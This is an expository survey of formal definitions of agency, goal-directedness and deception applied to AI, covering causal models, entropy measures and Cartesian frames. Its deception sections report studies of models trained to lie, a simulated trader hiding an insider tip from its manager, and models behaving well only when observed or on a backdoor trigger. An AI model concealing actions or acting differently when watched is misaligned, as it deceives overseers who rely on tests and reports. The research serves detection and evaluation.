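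Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, no behaviour could show that the mouse wanted to fall in. MEG is zero in the first case, and also in the second if we model both moves as equally good. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since the mouse's behaviour provides none in either case. Their objection about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and we can't tell which from experiments with a single piece of cheese. They also show that the calculation becomes intractable when two mice respond to each other's choices.

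Rajcic and Søgaard hold that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this, saying that MEG measures what evidence a set of variables provides and that the choice of variables matters a great deal. For example, any deterministic policy is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure how far a language model aims at the text it writes.

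### Tests on language models

A low score on a task may mean that a system is not trying or that it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise MEG and similar measures for mixing these up. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with an error of about 10% per measurement. With four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. Suppose a model's accuracy in a separate measuring test implies that it could reach 16.8 cm, but it only reaches 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 −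 15), or about 0.67.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method now matters more than the ranking. The method depends on dividing a task into the right abilities. If combining several skills is itself an ability, a model that measures well and builds well may be unable to do both together, and its low score would be mistaken for a lack of effort.

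*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in a grid with optimal ones, and also decodes the model's internal activity into a rough map of where it is and where the goal is. The moves were broadly consistent with this map, but according to the paper, there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

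### Who chooses the variables?

The choice of variables can change which part of a system counts as the agent. Kenton and colleagues show this with a blueprint, the thermometer that a factory builds from it, and the accuracy of the thermometer's readings. With all three variables in the model, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and accuracy its utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it omits accuracy instead, the blueprint remains the decision but the thermometer becomes the utility. These answers are consistent, because someone chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer and wanted that thermometer for its correct readings.

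Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement of agency depends on choices like this: where the system ends, which causal variables show whether it is the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Without some restriction on goals, a rock would count as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

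*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. It proposes that only systems capable of the highest of three levels of information processing can be agents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also looks for agency inside the system, in how its higher-level laws act on its parts, and argues that relying on an external agent to draw the boundary leads to an infinite regress. But its formal account explains only how a system initiates actions, not how it determines its own boundary.

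Other recent work accepts that the experimenter has to make modelling choices. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon as part of the description of an experiment. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates whether a system is stable enough to have well-defined actions from whether those actions affect what happens outside it. It also warns that modelling choices can make a system look like an agent, as when a modeller treats a timetable set from outside as the system's own choice.

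Much of the vagueness in "agent" has therefore moved into the choice of variables. The definition is still an improvement, because it separates cases that the ordinary word does not, and it exposed a mistake about recommenders that several experts had missed. Some choices of variables are also better than others. For example, a company might say that its recommender is not an agent because its weights are frozen, but retrain it every night on the day's clicks. The claim is correct if the variables describe a single afternoon. But to find out whether the recommender will learn to exploit a change in its users, one has to include the retraining, and the system is then an agent by the same definition.

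## Deception, defined once with causes and once with entropy

A chatbot's false answer may be a mistake, an accident or a lie. Whether it is deceptive depends on what the chatbot took to be true and why it gave that answer. Two papers try to define this exactly, using different mathematics. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) uses the causal models that Everitt and colleagues had applied to incentives. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) uses entropy and mutual information.

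### The causal definition

Ward's definition applies to a structural causal game, which is a structural causal influence model where two or more agents have their own decisions and utilities. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give it in three clauses. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
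2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

S need not say anything false, so the definition also covers misleading truths and omissions. This matters because a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without making a false one, as Anthropic's alignment researchers point out.

Belief depends only on behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

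Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, work out the definition of intention in detail. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start it. So he intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car. Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set Y such that, for some alternative policy π̂,

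E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held at the values it has under π].

Y must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects like the car. The definition holds Y fixed only in the settings of the noise variables where this is necessary.

A bluff shows how the clauses fit together. Suppose a player gets a high card nine times in ten and a low card otherwise, and then raises or checks. The opponent sees the play but not the card, and folds or calls. The player gets 2 points if the opponent folds, plus 1 point for raising on a high card or checking on a low one. The opponent gets 1 point for folding against a high card or calling against a low one. (The payoffs come from a war game that Sahbane and colleagues analyse, with cards here in place of armies.)

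The player does best to raise every time, and the opponent does best to fold to a raise and call a check. Always raising averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points, while the honest policy of checking on a low card averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. But if the opponent were certain to fold, the honest policy would average 3, because a player with a low card would get 2 points for the fold and 1 for checking. That is more than 2.9, so a player who raises on a low card intends the opponent to fold.

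The opponent believes that the card is high, since it would also have folded after seeing a high card and would have called after seeing a low one. When the card is low, this belief is false. The last clause requires only that the player not believe the card is high. The player meets this requirement because it raises whatever the card is and so, by this definition of belief, has no belief about its own card, even though it can see the card. The bluff therefore counts as deception, but "belief" here differs from its ordinary meaning.

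### What the graph can rule out

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and that every graph with such a path has at least one model in which the agent does intend the outcome. The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is the same, but the two notions can differ within a particular model. For example, the recommender whose gripping posts tire its users has an instrumental control incentive on their tiredness, but it does not intend to tire them, since it would show the same posts if they were going to be tired anyway.

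S can therefore deceive T only if a path leads from S's decision through T's decision to S's utility. The definition of belief also implies that nobody can be deceived about something they observe. These conditions can rule deception out but can't establish it, since a tutoring program that earns more when its pupils do well has the same path and need not deceive anyone.

Sahbane and colleagues trained agents in two small games and tried to prevent deception by cutting the path, as in the path-specific objectives described earlier. In the war game, this produced the best honest policy. In the other game, S sees a number and reports it to T, who bets on it, and one time in ten S would gain more if T bet on the wrong number. With the path cut, S could not influence T and learned nothing. An alternative method, which checked each candidate policy against the definition and rejected the deceptive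 ones, found the best honest policy in both games. It tested every possible setting, which is feasible only because the games are tiny.

### Finding intentions without knowing goals

The formula for intention requires the agent's utility function and its own model of the world, which nobody can look up for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it behaves differently when that outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

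They tried the test on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help with its first answer.

The test can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or shifted its balance between being helpful and being harmless. Adding a sentence to a prompt can change anything a language model infers from it, so it doesn't isolate a single change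 the way an intervention in a causal model does.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) turned the test into a multiple-choice benchmark. For instance, a model that recommends a painkiller for a headache should switch to another helpful option if the user has already taken one. GPT-4 and the largest models from several other families scored almost perfectly, and the smallest models scored lowest. But switching correctly takes reasoning, so a low score may reflect a lack of ability rather than intention.

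### Training models to lie about fruit

Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues tested the belief clause in *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023), under Ward's supervision. Each question came with a short passage containing the answer. They trained one judge to mark answers correctly and another to make systematic errors on questions about fruit. They then trained language models to satisfy the faulty judge, using about 2,600 examples and varying the share about fruit.

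A version of GPT-3.5 trained only on questions about fruit was truthful on 13% of test questions. Half the test questions had nothing to do with fruit, so the falsehoods had spread to other subjects. Adding two worked examples that weren't about fruit to the prompt raised the figure to 27%. When the training questions were mixed, larger models were better at confining their falsehoods to fruit.

The researchers changed the passage to find out whether a model believed its false answers. One GPT-3.5 model answered that apples are high in potassium when the passage said they were low in it, and that they are not a good source when the passage said they were high in it. A model that keeps contradicting the passage must be using it, so Hofstätter and colleagues counted this as lying. If the answer stayed the same whatever the passage said, they called the belief unidentifiable and looked at the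 model's choices instead. Those choices could conflict with each other. A model that maintained that bananas are green suggested that a child who loved yellow should paint an apple, but it offered a banana to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow.

Only an informal argument supports the intention clause, namely that models trained to be rated truthful intend to be rated truthful. The argument is weak because, under Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, that goal may belong to the training process rather than the trained model.

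A more recent experiment comes closer to testing intention. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, play an automated trader that had used an inside tip and then had to report to a manager. In one version of the prompt, the manager knew nothing beyond the report. In the other, she already knew about the tip, so trying to mislead her would be pointless. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma, and 13 points higher for Qwen, when she did not know. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. With positively framed questions it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negatively framed ones it was only 8 points and 1 point.

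Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so Shkolnikov measured these preferences before the model produced an answer. In a separate test with factual questions, about one answer in five was false in the cases where the random choice could produce a false answer. This happened even when the model preferred the true answer. Such a false answer looks like a lie in a transcript, but it wasn't chosen for its effect on anyone.

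Shkolnikov also argues that no experiment so far has shown a deceptive objective to be the model's own, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. Concealment was 48 points lower for Gemma and 24 points lower for Qwen when the models were given an objective and a reason for concealment than when they were told the exact tactic. Ward's definition applies wherever the goal came from. That seems right for deception, since a swindler's hired assistant deceives people too, but the goal's origin matters for predicting what a model will do under a different prompt.

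### Young's entropy account

Young covers a narrower subject, two ways an AI system can fail the people it works for. In deceptive alignment, the system understands what people want but pursues something else, and behaves well while they are watching. In goal drift, which Young also calls confusion, the system sincerely pursues a goal that differs from the intended one. Young imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want natural gardens of native plants. Alpha, the drifted gardener, plants imported tulips in hexagons and enthusiastically explains why they are beautiful. Beta, the deceptive one, prefers low-maintenance grass but plants native flowers whenever the owner visits.

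Let G be the human's intended goal, A the agent's actual goal and B its behaviour, and let O be 1 when someone is observing and 0 otherwise. (Young writes H for the human's goal, but H also stands for entropy.) For a well-aligned system, Young expects

I(G; A) ≈ H(G), I(A; B) ≈ H(A) and I(B; O | A) ≈ 0.

In goal drift, I(G; A) is much smaller than H(G), while behaviour still reflects the agent's goal whether or not anyone is watching. In deceptive alignment,

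I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0),

I(G; B | O = 1) > I(A; B | O = 1),

I(A; B | O = 0) > I(G; B | O = 0).

Goal drift therefore loses information between the human's goal and the agent's goal, and deceptive alignment loses it between the agent's goal and its observed behaviour.

Suppose half of all owners want wildflowers and half want vegetables. Whatever the owner wants, half of all gardeners prefer grass and half prefer moss. Suppose also that gardeners plant what the owner wants when watched and what they prefer otherwise. When they are watched, their behaviour carries 1 bit of information about the owner's goal and none about their own. When they are unwatched, the reverse is true. This meets all three conditions for deceptive alignment. If gardeners always plant what they prefer, they meet the conditions for goal drift instead.

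But suppose every gardener prefers grass. Then A no longer varies, so every mutual information that includes it is zero, and the first condition for deceptive alignment fails even though each gardener is deceiving its owner exactly as before. The quantities therefore describe a population of agents with different goals, whereas a company usually wants to know about one model.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on which goal is paired with which. If every gardener wants to grow vegetables when the owner wants wildflowers, and wildflowers when the owner wants vegetables, then I(G; A) is 1 bit, the same as for perfect alignment. The same problem occurs with statements in Hofstätter's models, where answers that always contradict the passage carry as much information about it as answers that always agree with it.

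Young proves no theorems and reports no measurements. The distinction between the two gardeners is useful, but it is clear from the story without the formulas, so Shannon's warning about exciting words applies.

### Three cases

| Case | Causal definition | Young's account |
|---|---|---|
| A bluff in a card game | Deception | No verdict |
| A model repeats a falsehood it has learned | Not deception if the model also acts on the falsehood | Aligned, if its goal is the intended one |
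| A model behaves well only when observed | Deception if it behaves well in order to influence the observer | Deceptive alignment |

Young's account does not apply to the bluff. The player is not supposed to serve the opponent's goals, and the opponent sees every bet, so there is no unobserved behaviour to compare with the observed behaviour.

A model can repeat a common misconception even if its goal is to give accurate answers, as its designers intended, and it pursues that goal whether or not anyone is watching. Such a model meets all of Young's conditions for a well-aligned system. The account has no variable for facts about the world, so "confusion" in Young's title can only mean confusion about goals.

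The causal definition separates a model that believes the misconception from one that repeats it to please a rater. It has trouble with a model that repeats the misconception regardless of evidence. The definition implies that this model does not believe what it repeats, because no observation would change its behaviour, and only the intention clause keeps it from counting as a deceiver. Hofstätter and colleagues' label for this case, "unidentifiable", is more cautious than the definition.

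The two accounts disagree most clearly about some models that behave well only when observed. Suppose a model behaves well while a company tests it and badly after release. If it would have misbehaved in the tests had it been certain to be released, it was behaving well in order to be released. The company releases it because it falsely believes the model is safe, and the causal definition counts this as deception. But a developer could train a different model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and that phrase might never come up in testing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether such a model is strategically deceptive or merely has a conditioned reflex. Making its release certain would not change its behavior, so by the causal definition it does not deceive the company. Young's quantities cannot distinguish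 the two models if we assign them the same goals, because both models do the same things in the same conditions.

### What a tester must already know

Nobody has yet run the causal test properly on a model that behaves well only when observed. Hofstätter and colleagues left deceptive alignment out of their experiments because it would require a formal account of whether a system knows that it is an AI and that someone is training or testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues studied 15 models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that their internal activity differs between evaluation and deployment. A model that can tell the two apart might also recognise a promise that it will certainly be released as part of a test.

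Smith and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess an animal's desires, since most animals want to eat, flee, fight or mate, but we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. A prompt intended to test a belief may also change it or start a role-play. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. But when Gemini was playing characters from a popular honesty benchmark, it almost always stopped as soon as they told it to.

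Asking a model what it believed earlier doesn't solve this problem. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only that they had done so. When asked later which they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned them a secret option, they put about 99.9% of the probability on it. So the models could report a secret option when they had one, but in the first case they hadn't chosen one. Shkolnikov makes a similar objection to *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which compares a model's answer with its later answer to an easier question.

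Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these difficulties. Researchers could rely on a model's written reasoning, but this would miss any deception that doesn't appear there. They could also study models that take actions, since a model's actions can contradict its statements. Smith and colleagues think such methods help but don't solve the problem.

Young accepts that nobody can directly observe an agent's actual goal and proposes an experiment to infer it. An agent in a simple grid world would earn rewards for collecting ordinary items during evaluation, and larger rewards for collecting secret items at other times. Researchers would infer its goal from what it learned to value when unobserved, then measure how much its behaviour reveals about that goal (the mutual information) in each condition. But a goal inferred from unobserved behaviour will almost automatically match that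 behaviour. And if the agent always wants the secret items, its goal never varies, so the mutual information would be zero in both conditions. The researchers would have to train many agents with different secret preferences.

A tester can measure I(B; O), the information a model's behaviour carries about whether it is being observed, without knowing the model's goals. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of unobserved trials and never when observed, with equal numbers of each. I(B; O) is then about 0.05 bits, which is harder to interpret than the two percentages. Neither measure explains why the model behaves differently when observed. To find out, the tester has to change what the model can gain by influencing the observer, for instance by making its release certain, and see whether the difference disappears.

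## The boundary between agent and world, drawn with Cartesian frames

Decision theory starts with an agent facing an environment. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so it has no given boundary, and people can divide the same world in several ways. Suppose a company uses two language models, a writer and a reviewer, to produce press releases, and both must approve a release before it goes out. We can treat the writer as an agent whose environment includes the reviewer, or we can treat the pair as one agent. Whether "the agent" can get a release published depends on this choice, because the pair can do it but the writer can't do it alone.

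Garrabrant's Cartesian frames include the boundary between agent and world in the description, so people can compare different boundaries drawn on the same set of possible worlds. The name refers to Descartes, who held that the soul is separate from the physical world, and to the Cartesian product, which here pairs each of the agent's options with each of the environment's.

### Options, environments and worlds

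A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple

C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of ways the environment might be, and · is a function that assigns a world a · e in W to each option a and environment e. Written as a table, with options as rows and environments as columns, a small frame looks like a payoff table from game theory, except that its cells hold worlds instead of payoffs. It contains no probabilities or preferences, because it describes what an agent could do and not what it will or should do.

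The standard example, from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, is an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A fact is the set S of worlds in which it is true. Garrabrant defines four relations between an agent and a fact.

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
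- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It controls S if it can both ensure and prevent S.
- It observes S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a that matches a₀ wherever a leads to a world in S and matches a₁ wherever a leads to a world outside S.

Observing a fact therefore means being able to make any choice depend on it. The agent in the table controls whether it has an umbrella. Carrying the umbrella ensures that the agent either has an umbrella or is in the sun, but the agent cannot prevent that outcome, because neither row contains only "no umbrella, rain". It does not observe the rain, because no row matches "carry" in the rain and "leave" in the sun.

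Now let the agent look out of the window before it decides. This adds two options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry if and only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry if and only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

For any two of these four rows, one of the four gives the first row's outcome if it rains and the second row's outcome if it doesn't. The agent therefore observes whether it rains. It still controls whether it has an umbrella, and now also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

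All four rows have the same status in the table, as Garrabrant intended. We naturally think of "carry" and "leave" as the real actions and the other two rows as policies built from them. But we could also take matching the weather and defying it as the basic choices, which would make "carry" the complicated policy of matching the weather if it rains and defying it if it is sunny.

The definitions can give odd results when an agent might not exist. Suppose we add a third column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born. All four entries in that column are the same world. The agent can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, because the meteor might strike, so it controls nothing. It can still ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor. It also counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, even though it is never born if that happens. All its options lead to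 the same world in that case, so it trivially has an option that matches any plan to do one thing if the meteor strikes and another if it doesn't. Garrabrant restores the lost control with an operation called "assuming", which deletes the columns that do not fit an assumption. If we assume there is no meteor, the agent has all its old powers again.

### Why no agent observes what it controls

Suppose an agent controls S, and pick any column e. Since the agent can ensure S, some row a₁ has a₁ · e in S. Since it can prevent S, some row a₀ has a₀ · e outside S. If the agent also observed S, it would have a row a that matches a₀ when S is true and a₁ when S is false, which would make S false if it is true and true if it is false. But if a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S, and if a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictions, so no such row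 exists and the agent cannot observe S.

In a Cartesian frame with a nonempty set of possible environments, an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact. The proof requires only one environment in which the agent's choice affects the fact, so it establishes the stronger result that an agent can observe a fact only if its choices make no difference to that fact in any possible environment.

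A person can read a thermometer and then turn up the heating without observing and controlling the same fact, because the worlds in a frame can be whole histories. The person observes the temperature at nine o'clock and controls the temperature at ten.

The result is more useful when it isn't obvious that an agent controls something. Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's article, has to decide whether to take a ten-dollar bill. Suppose a machine shows her a forecast of her decision that is always right. Then there are only two possible worlds, one where the forecast is "take" and she takes the bill, and one where it is "leave" and she leaves it. If she is free to do either, she controls the forecast, so she cannot observe it in the theorem's sense. She can read the display, but she cannot have every possible way of responding to it, because there is no world in which she does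 the opposite. If we describe her as seeing an infallible forecast and then responding however she likes, some cells of the frame's table have no world to fill them. The theorem doesn't determine what Emmy should do, but it shows that we have to drop the assumption that her response is unrestricted.

"Observe" here means something very different from its ordinary sense. An agent with only one option can trivially carry out every conditional policy, so it observes every fact, even if it is blind. An agent that can choose any world observes only trivial facts. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive and replies that the framework is about choices, so the closest thing to an input is whatever an agent can make its choices depend on.

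That reply works for the all-powerful agent but less well for agents with restricted options. If we delete "carry if and only if it is sunny" from the four-row umbrella table, perhaps because nobody would choose it, the agent can still look out of the window and take an umbrella when it rains. But under the definition it no longer observes the rain, because no row matches "leave" in the rain and "carry" in the sun. Likewise, a content filter that can delete abusive posts but cannot delete only the harmless ones does not count as observing which posts are abusive. By Carnap's standards, the definition is exact and yields theorems, but it loses similarity to the ordinary concept in cases that matter for AI systems, since designers often remove options on purpose.

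### Comparing two frames

Much of the theory is about relations between frames over the same worlds. The basic relation is a morphism. From C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆), a morphism is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. The function g translates C's options into D's, and h translates D's environments back into C's. The equation requires both routes to lead to the same world. According to Garrabrant's slides, we can think of a morphism as an interface through which C's agent deals with D's environment, and its existence as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

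To see why, suppose C's agent can ensure S with option a. Then g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) is in S for every f, so D's agent can ensure S with g(a). One morphism from the two-row umbrella table to the four-row table sends "carry" to "carry", "leave" to "leave" and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the four-row agent can ensure that its umbrella matches the weather and the two-row agent cannot.

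Two frames are equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. If we add a row for carrying the umbrella while whistling, and whistling isn't part of how the worlds are described, the new row is a copy of "carry" and gives the agent no new power. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* calls this "biextensional equivalence" and defines it with morphisms. There must be a morphism in each direction, and composing the two, in either order, may replace an option or environment only with a duplicate of itself.

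Whether two rows are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. A function p from detailed worlds to coarser ones turns a frame over the detailed worlds into one over the coarser worlds by replacing each cell w with p(w). Dropping detail this way never changes whether the agent controls a fact that both descriptions can express, but it can change what the agent observes.

For instance, suppose our agent has no window but can look up the weather on its phone, and each world specifies whether it looked. The agent can carry the umbrella without looking, leave it without looking, look and carry it only if it rains, or look and carry it only if it is sunny. It does not observe the rain, because no option lets it carry the umbrella *without looking* if it rains and leave it *without looking* if it is sunny. If the worlds no longer specify whether it looked, the table becomes the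 four-row table above, and the agent observes the rain.

The same goes for a language model that can check whether it is being monitored only by running a command that leaves a trace in a log. The model observes the monitoring if the worlds leave out the log, but not if they include it. Two testers could disagree about whether the model "can see" that it is being monitored just because one includes the log and the other doesn't, and a frame makes the source of their disagreement easy to find.

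### An agent inside another agent

In game theory, players do not usually overlap, so it is hard to describe a member of a team and the team itself as two agents. Frames allow this. From the writer's point of view, the press releases look like this:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Writer approves | published | not published |
| Writer withholds | not published | not published |

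The writer can prevent publication but cannot ensure it. The pair's frame has four rows, one for each combination of decisions, and a single column, so the pair controls publication.

Garrabrant calls C's agent a subagent of D's agent if C's agent is playing a game that helps decide what D's agent does. Let the cells of the game's table be options in B, with a ⋄ x the option that results when C's agent chooses a and the rest of the game turns out as x. C must then be equivalent to a frame whose rows are A, whose columns are pairs (x, f), and whose cells are

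(a ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

In our case, a is the writer's decision, x is the reviewer's, and a ⋄ x is the pair of decisions. The reviewer is part of the environment in the writer's frame and part of the agent in the pair's frame.

The definition also covers an agent that has made a commitment. If the writer promises never to approve a release about a rival company, the writer with the promise is a subagent of the writer without it. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* distinguishes two kinds of subagent. An additive subagent, such as the writer who made the promise, has fewer options. A multiplicative subagent, such as the writer on a two-person team, has less refined options, because each of the writer's choices settles only part of what the team does.

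Every subagent relation combines commitment and membership. If C's agent is a subagent of D's, it plays a game whose outcomes are options for D's agent. Deleting the options that the game can never produce amounts to a commitment by D's agent. Every remaining option is a possible outcome of the game, so C's agent relates to what is left as a member relates to a team. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this decomposition as a theorem, which gives some support to Garrabrant's decision to use one word for both relations.

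But the definition does not always fit the word "sub". People usually imagine a subagent as smaller than the whole, but two agents can be subagents of each other even when their frames are not equivalent. Suppose the company changes its rules so that the writer can publish a release, hold it, or let the reviewer decide. The pair still has two real options, to publish or to hold. The writer is a subagent of the pair because the writer is a member of it. The pair is also a subagent of the writer, because the writer's frame becomes equivalent to the pair's if the writer commits never to delegate. The writer's original frame is not equivalent to the pair's, because it has a third row, for letting the reviewer decide, that duplicates neither of the others.

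### Time without a clock

A Cartesian frame does not represent time, but the theorem about observing and controlling suggests how to recover it. If an agent can observe only what its choice cannot affect, then what it observes is in some sense earlier than what it controls.

Suppose an AI assistant asks a user one of two questions, the user answers yes or no, and the assistant goes ahead with a task or stops. The assistant's options are complete plans. It has 2 questions and 4 ways to map the answer to an action, which makes 8 rows. The user can answer yes to both questions, no to both, yes to only the first, or yes to only the second, which makes 4 columns. In this frame, the assistant does not observe the answer, because its choice of question can't depend on an answer it has not yet received.

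To represent the moment after the assistant asks its question, we move the choice of question to the environment's side of the table, which Garrabrant calls "externalizing". Once we merge duplicates, the columns are the 4 combinations of question and answer. A row now specifies an action for each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rows. The assistant has lost control of the question, but it now observes both question and answer. There are more rows than before because a plan that asked the first question did not previously need to specify what the assistant would have done after asking the second.

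Repeating this step gives a sequence of frames, each describing the agent from some moment onwards. Garrabrant proves that, along any such sequence, the set of facts the agent controls can only shrink and the set it observes can only grow. This matches how people experience time, though it isn't built into the definition of a frame. But this is not yet a way of discovering time, because someone still has to say which parts of the history to externalize first. The frame doesn't determine that the question came before the answer.

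### What came with Chu spaces

A Chu space over a set W consists of two sets and a function that maps each pair of elements, one from each set, to an element of W. A Cartesian frame has the same definition, so everything mathematicians have proved about Chu spaces also holds for frames. This includes results about the algebra of morphisms, the symmetry between rows and columns, and several standard ways of combining two spaces.

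Some of these combinations have a convincing interpretation. The standard "product" of two Chu spaces, which mathematicians defined for reasons unrelated to agents, has a row for each pair of rows, one from each space, and keeps the columns of both. Take a frame for rainy days, with rows "carry" and "leave" and the single column "rain", and a matching frame for sunny days. Their product has 2 × 2 = 4 rows and 1 + 1 = 2 columns, and is exactly the umbrella table for an agent that looks out of the window.

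The "tensor", which is supposed to combine two agents into a team, is less convenient. Its columns are the morphisms from one frame to a copy of the other with its rows and columns swapped. Applying it to the writer's frame and the reviewer's frame under the original rules gives two columns. In one, a release goes out when both approve. In the other, no release ever goes out, so the combined team no longer controls publication. The second column appears because nothing in the two separate frames rules out a third party who blocks everything. If the worlds recorded each model's decision, only the correct column would remain. Garrabrant calls such extra columns "spurious environments". The borrowed theorem about tensors is correct, but the tensor is not quite the notion of a team that he needed, so he introduces variants of the standard operations, "sub-sums" and "sub-tensors", that can leave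 some of these columns out.

The results about agency had to be proved separately, including the theorem that observation and control exclude each other, the decomposition of subagents, and the equivalence of several definitions of observation. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* lists definitions of observation that look quite different from the one above. Under one, an agent observes a fact if we can split its frame into the case where the fact is true and the case where it is false, take the product of the two, and get back an equivalent frame. Under another, an agent with at least one option observes a fact if handing the fact over to the agent and then back to the environment leaves an equivalent frame.

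A definition reached by several routes is less likely to be arbitrary, which bears on Wentworth's complaint about ad hoc definitions. Using several routes resembles his advice to approach a concept from different directions, though these routes all lie within one formalism. Under all of them, a blind agent with a single option observes everything, and deleting a silly option can stop an agent from observing the rain. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that they capture observation as people ordinarily understand it.

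### Who fills in the table?

The main argument for Cartesian frames is that they describe several views of the same agent in one language. The writer alone, the pair, the writer after a promise and the writer an hour later are all tables over the same worlds, and theorems relate what each can observe and control. An influence diagram can show any one of these agents, but whoever draws it has to choose the variables first, while a frame needs only a set of worlds and a way of dividing the choices.

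But someone still has to specify the possible worlds and the options for both agent and environment, and much of the vagueness in "agent" remains in those choices. We can swap the two sides of any frame, so that the weather becomes the agent and chooses between rain and sun, while the person with the umbrella becomes its environment. By the formal definition, the weather then controls whether it rains. Kenton and colleagues' definition is at least meant to exclude a rock that blocks a pipe. Cartesian frames aren't designed to identify which systems are agents, and they can't be used to search a neural network for one.

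The choice of rows can also change what we conclude about a real system. For example, a language model with frozen weights might always pick its most probable next word. If we treat the weights as fixed, the model responds to each prompt in only one way, so its table has one row and it trivially observes everything. If the rows are instead all the settings of the weights that training might have produced, the table has a great many rows. The model then observes a feature of its prompt only if, for any two settings, some third setting behaves like the first when the feature is present and like the second when it is absent. This larger table is more informative, but it describes the training process at least as much as the model, as in Kenton and colleagues' treatment of frozen networks.

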